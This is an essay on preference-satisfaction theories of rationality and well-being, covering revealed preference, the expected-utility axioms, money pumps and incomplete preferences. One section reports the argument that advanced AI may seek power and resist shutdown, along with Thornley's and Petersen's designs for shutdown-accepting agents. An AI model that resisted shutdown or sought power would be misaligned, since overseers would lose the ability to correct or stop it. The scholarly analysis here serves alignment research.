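# Preference satisfaction as the standard of rational choice and well-being: its assumptions, its rivals and its use in AI alignment

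## What preferences are and what they are used to define

Preference satisfaction is the idea that people do best when they get what they prefer. Writers in economics, decision theory (the formal study of choice), moral philosophy and, more recently, AI research use it to define rational choice and well-being. On the usual definitions, a person chooses rationally when she takes the option most likely to get her what she prefers, and her life goes better the more of her preferences are satisfied. In the broadest sense, a preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, but people use the word for several kinds of ranking.

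Suppose Nadia can spend Friday evening visiting her aunt in hospital, going to a friend's birthday dinner, going to bed early, or lying on the sofa with her phone. She thinks the visit would be best, all things considered, because her aunt has seen nobody all week. She would have the most fun at the dinner. She knows the early night would do her the most good, because she has slept badly for a month and has a cold coming on. Instead, she lies on the sofa with her phone until one in the morning.

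Which of the four did she prefer? English allows any of the answers. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, sorts everyday talk of preference into kinds, and most of them turn up in Nadia's evening. An enjoyment comparison is about liking, and puts the dinner first. A choice ranking records only what someone picks, which is all a waiter wants to know when he asks whether she would prefer the soup or the salad; it puts the sofa first. A comparative evaluation is a judgement that one thing is better than another. It can be partial, made by a single standard, as when Nadia ranks the early night top for her own health and advantage. Or it can be total and take in everything she thinks relevant, and her thought about her aunt seems to be of this kind. (Hausman also lists favouring, the sense in which a hiring rule gives preference to some group. Nobody has to like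 or admire the group for that, and it has little to do with the theory of choice.)

What Nadia judges to be good for her can differ from what is good for her. She happens to be right about the early night, but if she had needed company more than sleep, her ranking by her own advantage would have put the wrong option first.

### Three jobs for one concept

Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, a comment on Amartya Sen's work, says that economists tend to use a single preference ranking for three purposes. They use it to explain behaviour, since the theory of individual choice assumes that people act to satisfy their preferences as far as they can. They use it to define welfare, since welfare economists take a person to be better off the more her preferences are satisfied, and build their measures of social welfare from individual preferences. They also use it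 to define rationality, taking the rational act to be the one that most satisfies the person's preferences. Anderson thinks this habit is so ingrained that economists rarely consider an alternative.

Each of these uses of preference is reasonable, but they call for different rankings. Predicting what Nadia will do on her next free Friday requires the ranking that puts the sofa first, while improving her life requires the one that puts the early night first. Someone who asks whether she acted rationally will probably look at her judgement about her aunt and say that she fell short by her own standards. If an economist infers a single ranking from what she does and uses it for all three purposes, then her evening on the sofa was by definition both rational and the best thing for her, and no further fact about her could count against this.

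Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, warned that satisfying the preference a choice reveals need not leave the chooser personally better off, as *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2017) puts it. For example, people keep promises that have become a nuisance and vote for taxes that will cost them money. Sen later called acting on a principle or norm in this way "commitment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* concludes from his argument that one can treat preferences as judgements about one's own welfare or as the basis of one's choices, but not as both at once.

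Preference satisfaction has the most rivals in its second use, as a definition of well-being. Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and philosophers usually choose between three accounts of it.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. On their view, the dinner's value to Nadia depends on how much she would have enjoyed it, and anything that never affects her experience makes no difference to her well-being.

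The preference-satisfaction theory, also called the desire-satisfaction or desire-fulfilment theory, holds that well-being consists in getting what one wants, and that stronger desires count for more. Heathwood points out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that standard forms of the theory require only that the desired thing happen. If Nadia wants her aunt to recover and the aunt does, that is good for Nadia even if she never hears of it.

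Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whatever her attitude to them.

The three accounts agree most of the time, since people generally want friends and enjoy having them. They disagree about a recluse who truly has no interest in friendship. He is missing something according to the objective-list theory, but not according to the preference-satisfaction theory. For hedonism, it depends on whether company would make him happier despite his lack of interest.

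### From pleasure to preference

Until the end of the nineteenth century, most economists thought that the pursuit of pleasure drives people's decisions, and they used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure. They explained preference in terms of utility, so that a person prefers X to Y if X gives her more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the move away from this view to criticisms by Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure how much pleasure a person gets from a thing, so he wanted social scientists to stick to the order in which people rank things. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further and argued for abandoning quantities of utility altogether, although they still regarded a preference as an evaluation in somebody's mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms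 of choices, without reference to the mind.

A revealed preference, in the sense that grew out of Samuelson's work, is a preference identified from what someone chooses. The approach depends on people choosing consistently. For example, the weak axiom of revealed preference requires that someone who picks X when Y is available never picks Y over X from another menu that offers both. Samuelson hoped to derive everything that the theory of preferences implied about what consumers buy from conditions on observable behaviour. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), he partly succeeded, and Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950 by adding further conditions on choice. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to use a finite set of observed choices to construct a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred options. Economists now use such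 functions to predict choices they have not yet observed.

Preferences appealed to economists in large part because they could be measured. In 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou still believed that welfare is made up of states of consciousness. He proposed to measure those states in money, but saw that he could do so only indirectly, through people's desires and aversions. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists gave up the belief about consciousness and came to treat satisfied preferences as well-being itself, whereas Pigou had treated them as a sign of it. The difficulty of measuring well-being does not justify that step, just as having only a thermometer gives a doctor no reason to conclude that a fever is the height of the mercury.

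The other part of the appeal was moral. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi defended a principle of "preference autonomy", which says that when deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". A planner who follows this principle never has to tell people that she knows better than they do what is good for them. This may support less than Harsanyi wanted, because respect for a person's choices is a reason not to override them whether or not she is right about her own interests. Nadia's friends can leave her alone on her sofa out of respect for her and still think that she is doing herself no good there.

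When economists replaced amounts of pleasure with preference rankings, they also lost a straightforward way to compare gains between people. If utility is an amount of pleasure, it makes sense to ask whether an extra hundred pounds does more for a poor household than for a rich one. Two people's rankings have no common scale, so the question has no obvious answer. Quiggin (2002) singles out Lionel Robbins's 1938 claim that all such comparisons are "unscientific" as particularly influential in turning economists away from measured utility.

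AI researchers inherited the concept of preference through decision theory, which gave them their standard picture of a rational agent as one that picks the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. They later found a practical use for the concept in training chatbots. Nobody could write a formula for what people want from a chatbot, but it was easy to ask people which of two answers they preferred and to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on their choices.

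### Judgements or patterns of choice

Samuelson's proposal is still disputed. Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. On this view, a person prefers X to Y when she ranks X higher after weighing everything she judges relevant, including taste, money, duty and affection. This ranking is subjective because it is her own and depends on her beliefs, and it may be ignorant or careless. Her moral principles therefore help determine her preference, whereas in ordinary speech they might be reasons to act against what she prefers.

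Hausman thinks total rankings determine what people do, unless there is "a blunder in execution". Nadia's case is awkward for him. One could say that the pull of the sofa belonged in her total ranking, so she preferred the sofa and her thought about her aunt was only partial. Or one could say that she preferred the visit and blundered. Her behavior is consistent with both descriptions, so it doesn't show whether she did what she preferred.

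Defenders of revealed preference define a preference as a pattern in what a person chooses or would choose, not as a judgement. Beck sets out the two standard objections. The first is that inferring a preference from a choice requires knowing what the chooser believed. Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi paste because she has mistaken it for avocado cream, and anyone who infers from this that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her later choices badly. The second is that if preferring the vegetarian dish is nothing more than choosing it, the preference cannot cause the choice, and so cannot explain it.

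The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further difficulties. People have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as winning a particular lottery prize. Sensible people can also violate the consistency conditions. Suppose a guest stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. His two choices rank tea and going home in opposite orders, though the offer of cocaine presumably changed what he expected of the evening.

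Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of the objection about belief. Economists do need to consider what people believe when describing their options, so they would say that Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado. But Thoma argues that once economists have described the options as the chooser sees them, they can still treat the preference itself as a matter of what the person chooses.

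Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues against reading preferences as mental states, using her own breakfast as an example. One morning she drinks coffee and the next morning tea, with both in the house on both days. Her flatmate can explain this: she likes the taste of coffee better, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. In a formal model whose only options are "coffee" and "tea", her choices contradict each other. Indifference can't reconcile them, since she would have gone to some trouble for her chosen drink on each day. Her flatmate therefore has to describe the options in more detail, such as coffee on a day with a meeting or tea on a day without one, and may eventually have to add how good the tea is and whether she is using up the last bag. The model then contains preferences between these very detailed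 options, but in Thoma's view nobody needs to have had such preferences in mind. Her wish to stay calm explains the tea, and the model does not contain that wish. She concludes that reading preferences as mental states adds no explanation and requires attributing to people many attitudes that there is little reason to think they have.

She also sees an advantage in leaving out what goes on inside the chooser. A theory of consistent choice covers people who choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long thought, as well as the rats and pigeons to which researchers have applied the same models. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, adds that an explanation need not name a cause, because it can also unify, by showing that a single choice fits a wider pattern. An older defender of the approach, whom Thoma quotes, compared this to the way a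 map of England explains the terrain. The comparison may also show the limits of the idea, since a map shows where a hill is but not how it formed.

Beck answers that other views of preference can share revealed preference's advantages of staying silent about psychology. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects, and leave open what it is made of or how it works inside. Someone who thinks of preferences this way can ignore the psychological details just as freely and still say that preferences cause choices. Beck's reply seems right about generality, but it is less convincing against the breakfast example, where the doubt is whether anything in the chooser corresponds to such finely specified preferences.

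Which reading is better may also depend on what it is used for. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, concludes that the mental reading, which treats utilities and degrees of belief as real features of a person's psychology, suits describing how people decide. He thinks that telling people how they ought to decide requires the behavioural reading, in which utilities only represent preferences.

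Neither reading lets preferences define well-being, as economists have wanted them to. If preferences are patterns of choice, Nadia preferred the sofa. If they are total evaluations, she preferred either the sofa or the visit to her aunt, depending on how we describe her lapse. The early night would have done her the most good, but it doesn't rank first on either reading. Anyone who defines her well-being by her preferences has to say which preferences count and why satisfying them is good for her.

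## How consistent preferences become a utility function

A decision theorist can judge whether Nadia's choices are rational by checking whether her preferences are consistent, without knowing which of them are good for her. If they meet a few consistency conditions, he can give every outcome a number so that she always prefers the option with the highest number, or with the highest average number when the result is uncertain. These numbers are her utilities, and "maximising utility" describes someone who does what she most prefers.

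The simplest case involves no risk. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman imagines Jill listing her options on lined paper. She puts the ones she prefers on higher lines and the ones she ranks equally on the same line. Anyone can then number the lines with any numbers, as long as higher lines get higher ones. Economists call such a numbering an ordinal utility function, because it records only the order.

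Ordinal numbers, which record only the order of a person's preferences, are not enough to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with an example. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. But renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged and raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher. To compare gambles, the numbers must also record how far apart the outcomes are in the person's preferences.

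### A scale made of gambles

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, measured those distances by asking what risks a person would accept. Suppose Nadia has won a holiday and prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam (the encyclopedia's destinations). We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1. To place Bangkok between them, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that will send her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If the chance of Cardiff is 99%, she takes the ticket. If it is 10%, she takes Bangkok. Somewhere in between she ranks the two options equally, and if that happens at 75%, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

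The scale can now settle a choice that isn't obvious. Gamble G gives Nadia an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. Gamble H gives her a 50% chance of Cardiff, a 20% chance of Bangkok and a 30% chance of Amsterdam. G is more likely to keep her out of Amsterdam, but only H could take her to Cardiff. Weighting each utility by its probability gives the expected utilities (EU):

EU(G) = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.60

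EU(H) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.65

So she should prefer H. We can see why averaging makes sense by replacing Bangkok, in both gambles, with the ticket she ranks equal to it. G then gives her a 60% chance of Cardiff and H a 65% chance, with Amsterdam as the only other possibility. An expected utility on this scale is the chance of the best outcome in an equivalent gamble, so we can calculate it without asking how much Nadia would enjoy any of these cities.

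The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If Amsterdam had been 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4, the gambles would have been worth 3.4 and 3.6, and H would still have been worth more. In general, if u is one such scale for a person, every other one has the form a·u + b, where a is positive. Even a scale like this doesn't restore comparisons between people. Nadia's brother might also put Bangkok at 0.75, although Cardiff is his lifelong dream and she finds all three cities dull.

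### The four axioms

Replacing Bangkok with a ticket is legitimate only if Nadia's preferences have a certain structure. Let X ≽ Y mean that she ranks X at least as high as Y, and X ≻ Y that she prefers X to Y. Let pX + (1 − p)Z stand for a gamble that gives her X with probability p and Z otherwise. Each letter can itself stand for a gamble. In the form that the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are:

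- Completeness: she can compare any two options. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: her rankings carry over from one pair to the next. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides leaves her preference as it was. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

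Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. "Represents" means that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where EU(X) is the sum of p(x)·u(x) over X's possible outcomes x.

Continuity requires that some small enough risk of death be worth taking for $10. This can seem unreasonable, because many people feel that they wouldn't accept any such risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, even though a car might hit them on the way.

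Independence has a better-known problem, which the French economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version there are a hundred numbered tickets, and one of them wins. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people go for the $2,500. If u($0) is 0, their first choice implies that

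u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.66·u($2,400)

and so 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500). Their second choice implies the opposite. No utility function over these sums of money fits both, yet people who choose this way can explain themselves perfectly well. A one-in-a-hundred risk of ending up with nothing seems worse when they could have had a certain $2,400. Whether that makes them irrational depends partly on whether such a regret counts as part of the outcome.

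Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but not that utility is what motivates them. If Jill chooses a banana over an apple, the banana has the higher utility only because she prefers it, so its utility can't explain her choice. Hausman writes that utility "is not something people seek or accumulate". A miser and a nurse who gives away half her wages can both satisfy the axioms, and so count as maximising expected utility, although they want different things and neither may ever have thought about an average.

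### Paying for a cycle

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that people whose preferences violate them can end up paying for something they could have had for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 whose corrupt dean can offer him three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title costs him only $500 each time. But he also prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in title. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He then has the contract he started with but is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

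An academic who knew what was coming wouldn't fall for this. He would see that if he took B, he would then pay to get back to A, so he would buy C for $20 and stop there, which he would consider a fair trade.

Gustafsson's dean can exploit even an academic with such foresight by changing the order of the offers. The dean announces that the academic can pay $20 now to keep A and receive no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The academic works backwards. He would accept C at the last step, so turning down B would get him C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave him with B. He would rather have A, even after paying $20, so he pays to keep a contract he already has.

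Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson claims that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He is not predicting that people with cyclic preferences will go broke.

Hausman's second argument for transitivity is that if preferring something involves judging it better, then transitivity follows from the meaning of "better than." On this view, a person whose preferences run in a circle has made a mistake much like an error in arithmetic.

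### Options that are neither ranked nor equal

Completeness is harder to defend. It holds automatically on the revealed-preference view, because a person always does something, even if she only refuses to choose. But if preferences are judgements, people seem to lack many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

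The small-improvement argument is meant to show that someone who prefers neither of two options need not rank them equally. Thornley imagines someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she ranked them exactly equally, adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of money would make her prefer that pot. But she may well still prefer neither. In that case she did not rank the original two equally, and she has what Gustafsson and Thornley call a preferential gap between them.

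Philosophers disagree about what such a gap is. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses a similar argument about careers in accounting and skydiving to conclude that such options are comparable. They are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Others think the comparison is vague, so there is no fact about which option is better. Many writers call options incommensurable when no common unit measures them both, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that usage varies. Some gaps are surely only apparent, because the person already prefers one option and would realise this with more thought.

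Someone whose preferences have gaps can still choose sensibly in most situations. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected-utility function with a set of functions. The person then prefers X to Y only when every function ranks X higher. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) also conclude that arguments of the egg-and-album kind need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

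Gustafsson thinks they do. He begins with a simple trap that Ruth Chang described. A woman owns the egg, and a dealer offers to take it and let her choose between getting the album and buying the egg back for a dollar. Her preferences allow her to accept and then buy the egg back, which would mean paying a dollar for nothing. But they don't require her to do this, and she might just end up swapping her egg for the album. Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the offer, because accepting could leave her with something worse than the egg and couldn't get her anything she prefers to it.

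He then uses her caution against her. The dealer announces four offers in advance:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the egg and pays $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She keeps the egg and pays $2 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps the egg for the album | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | She keeps the egg |

Like the academic, she works backwards. She might accept or refuse offer 4, since a dollar makes no difference to a choice between the egg and the album. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album, or at best with the egg, which she doesn't prefer to the album. Being cautious, she would accept offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again she might accept or refuse. So refusing offer 1 could cost her $2 and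 couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

Thornley replies that she can escape simply by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she refuses offer 1, this rule stops her from accepting offer 2, because keeping the egg for $2 is worse than keeping it for $1. If she refuses offer 3, it stops her from accepting offer 4. She ends up with either the album or the egg and pays nothing. Thornley shows that the rule works generally for agents who know which trades are coming, can reason backwards and have transitive strict preferences. It never makes them act against a preference, because it only settles choices that their preferences leave open.

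Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether past options may guide a choice. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. On his view, once the woman has turned down the chance to keep the egg for $1, that offer is a sunk cost and gives her no reason to refuse to keep it for $2. But Thornley's rule doesn't make her give up anything she prefers, because she has no preference between the options in front of her, and it saves her a dollar. Thornley seems to be right, at least about what such a person can safely do. Gustafsson could still say that she has no good reason, at that moment, for picking one option over the other.

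Incomplete preferences also create a problem that doesn't involve dealers. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, Independence conflicts with a principle that seems obvious: someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one of the first gamble's possible prizes to at least one of the second's. People with incomplete preferences may therefore have to give up a principle that looked just as reasonable as completeness.

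### What coherence does and doesn't predict

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that an agent whose choices don't fit a utility function will sometimes pursue a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another one available to it. They conclude that sufficiently advanced systems will avoid such mistakes and so behave like maximisers of expected utility. Many of these writers add that such systems will probably seek power and resist being switched off.

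Thornley objects that the theorems these writers cite don't support the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's book contains money-pump arguments, but they rest on assumptions one can reject, and his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. Gustafsson also set out to show what rationality requires, whereas a prediction about AI depends on what engineers will build. An engineer who wants a system with preferential gaps could give it Thornley's rule.

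Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. Critics replied that the gaps would lead the agent into strategies that were plainly worse for it. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answers them with a formal rule related to Thornley's. Of the plans its preferences now permit, the agent discards any that were already worse than another plan available to it earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule can't be forced into a sure loss and won't drift into one by picking arbitrarily. The proofs cover both certain and uncertain outcomes, and they don't require full transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference.

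The rule might also gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences, until it behaved exactly like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to set off in either direction. For agents that don't know which choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that the rule fills in no gaps unless new options appear, and that even then there is a permanent limit on how many it can fill. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the agent now does all its gap-filling at the very start, when it picks a plan. The proofs about exploitation don't settle which plans the agent is willing to pick at that point, which is what matters for a shutdown button.

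Money pumps may still have some predictive value. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends them against critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah. The claim that there is a force towards goal-directedness is more modest than a theorem that guarantees it, and easier to believe. An agent that keeps paying to cycle through the same options has a reason to change, and its designers have a reason to change it.

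Even perfect coherence would reveal little about what an agent will do. Hausman gives the example of Peter, who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots. This preference violates the axioms only if it conflicts with his other preferences, such as a preference for being healthy. Whether it could be irrational in itself is a separate question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that expected utility theory, as a tool for analysing AI, offers no guidance on which preferences are acceptable and only weak information about how a system will behave.

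According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's choices of what to buy on a budget largely obeyed the axioms of revealed preference, and Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger language models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility. Some of the models Mazeika's team tested also had goals that few people would want them to pursue.

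## The ethical assumptions inside the theory of rational choice

Peter's preference for mouse droppings over carrots need not violate any axiom, and many decision theorists count this as a strength of their theory. They regard the theory as neutral about values because it allows any preferences that are consistent with one another. The idea goes back to David Hume, who saw nothing irrational in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". The philosopher John Broome calls the modern version moderate Humeanism. Moderate Humeans criticise some combinations of preferences, such as cycles, but they criticise a single preference only if it rests on a false belief. Extreme Humeans would not criticise even the combinations.

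Whether the theory really is neutral depends first on how its users describe the things people choose between.

### Maurice and his three holidays

Broome (1993) argues in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that moderate Humeanism is unstable. His example is a traveller called Maurice. Offered two options at a time, Maurice chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home, so his preferences form a cycle.

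Maurice can defend his preferences by saying that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering (Hm), but not if he stayed at home when he could have gone sightseeing in Rome (Hr). He therefore treats Hm and Hr as different options. His preferences are then Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm, which contain no cycle.

This defence of Maurice seems fair, but anyone can use it. The academic who paid his dean $60 to end up where he started could say that a full professorship is a different outcome when the alternative is an associate professorship than when it is an assistant professorship. If the description of every outcome includes the alternatives, each outcome appears in only one choice. A cycle needs the same outcome to appear in at least two, so no pattern of choices could contain a cycle, and transitivity would rule nothing out. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

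To avoid it, decision theorists need a rule about which differences between outcomes may matter. Broome considers two. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let Maurice divide outcomes as finely as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between them when their differences don't make a preference rational. Under either rule, somebody has to decide whether fear of looking like a coward is a good enough ground for a preference. If it is, Maurice is rational, but if it isn't, the same choices put him back in his cycle. Even a rule that excluded only differences that seem completely trivial would involve a judgement about what is worth caring about.

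Moderate Humeans can't accept such a rule, because it rules out some preferences considered on their own. Broome concludes that they must either become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans.

James Dreier tried to rescue them in 1996 by asking what Maurice does care about, rather than what he should care about. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) explains that Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer Hr to mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice, because whenever mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. But he can imagine the choice. If he would prefer Hr, his concern about cowardice is genuine. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational.

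Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves cities, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But she prefers home to Rome, because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She fails Dreier's test, since she would rather ski than stay at home whatever the alternative, yet her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. The test would therefore have to cover every imaginary pair of this kind, and Mamou doubts that people should have to go through them all to prove that they are rational.

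Even so, an extended version of Dreier's test is probably the Humean's best answer. Transitivity would still apply to people who don't care what they turned down. But economists could no longer tell from choices alone whether someone was rational, because that would depend on preferences nobody can act on.

Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, finds a related problem in Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory, which economists usually use to justify the theory. Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from choices, so it must be possible to offer a person a choice between any outcome and any gamble, like Nadia's choice between Bangkok and a ticket to Cardiff or Amsterdam. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between "home when he could have climbed" and a gamble in which climbing is not available. Savage's method therefore can't assign a utility to an outcome whose description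 mentions the alternatives. Yet transitivity is only convincing if the descriptions include everything the person cares about, and people care about what they gave up, as the regret in Allais's example shows. Sugden concludes that nobody can defend transitivity as a requirement of rationality within Savage's theory.

Mamou thinks that Broome asks decision theory to do something outside its scope. On this view, a decision theorist takes a description of the options as given, assumes that it includes everything relevant to the chooser, and checks the preferences for consistency. Maurice's preferences are inconsistent if his options are described as three outcomes but consistent if they are described as four, because these are different decision problems. A separate theory of how to describe choices would have to determine which problem he faces, and nobody has yet worked one out.

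This protects the axioms, but it also means that the axioms alone can never show that anyone is irrational. Mamou's own example is a well-known experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between health programmes for a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, most chose the certain programme. When the same programmes were described as letting 400 people die for certain or giving a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most chose the gamble. Calling these people inconsistent, as is usual, assumes that only the numbers of deaths and their probabilities matter, and not whether someone is "saved" or merely "does not die". This is an ethical assumption, though one that most people would gladly accept.

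### The last apple

Good manners cause the same trouble. In an example that Sen published in 1993, a dinner guest is offered a fruit bowl with a single apple in it and politely takes nothing, though she would have taken that apple if there had been another beside it. Her choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a standard condition which requires that someone who chooses an option from a larger menu also choose it from any smaller menu that includes it.

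Few people would call someone irrational for leaving the last apple but taking one when there are two. An economist can make these choices consistent by treating taking the last apple and taking one of two as different outcomes, because only the first is rude, but he has to know about manners to do so. Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent by comparing them with one another unless they also consider what the chooser is trying to do.

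Less admirable motives can produce the same pattern. *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit* (2025) models the "forbidden fruit effect", which psychologists have studied in drinking, eating and choosing what to watch, and points out that the effect also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a student orders lemonade in a bar that serves lemonade, beer and wine. When the university bans wine, she orders beer out of defiance. An economist could excuse her as he excused the guest, by treating "beer" and "beer after a ban" as different drinks. The two choices have the same structure, so if he excuses only the guest, he is relying on the view that politeness is a better reason than defiance.

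### Norms beyond means and ends

In *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, the philosopher Jean Hampton (1994) argues that the theory is more than good advice on getting what one wants, even when everyone agrees on how to describe the outcomes. She distinguishes two accounts of how the theory is supposed to describe reason. On David Gauthier's account, reason only finds means to ends, and expected utility theory makes that idea precise. On the account she finds in Savage, the theory sets a formal standard for reasoning that is not about means and ends. The difference matters because the axioms also restrict which preferences a person may have, and a rule about using effective means gives no obvious basis for those restrictions.

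In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a difficulty about fairness, which can be restated with a family. A father has one spare ticket to a football match and two daughters, Ana and Beth, who want it equally. He doesn't mind who gets it, so both outcomes have the same utility, say 1. Tossing a coin has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so he should be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving Ana the ticket. But he much prefers to toss the coin, because that gives both girls a chance. A fair procedure is part of what he wants, so he hasn't chosen a bad means to his end. He could satisfy the axioms by counting "Ana gets the ticket after a fair toss" as a separate outcome, but then he would need Broome's rule about which differences may matter. Otherwise he has to treat the toss as worthless in itself, which is an ethical view that many people reject.

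Sugden makes a similar point about completeness and transitivity. On Hume's view, desires are feelings, and feelings can't contradict one another as beliefs can. Sugden imagines Jane, who can have either £10 for certain or £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. She badly wants the £15,000, but her chance of winning it is 1 in 1,024, and she can't decide how to weigh her desire against the odds. She has no false beliefs and has made no error in reasoning, but her desires don't settle the question. Sugden suggests that reason may be like an algorithm from operations research, useful only for problems that happen to have the right structure.

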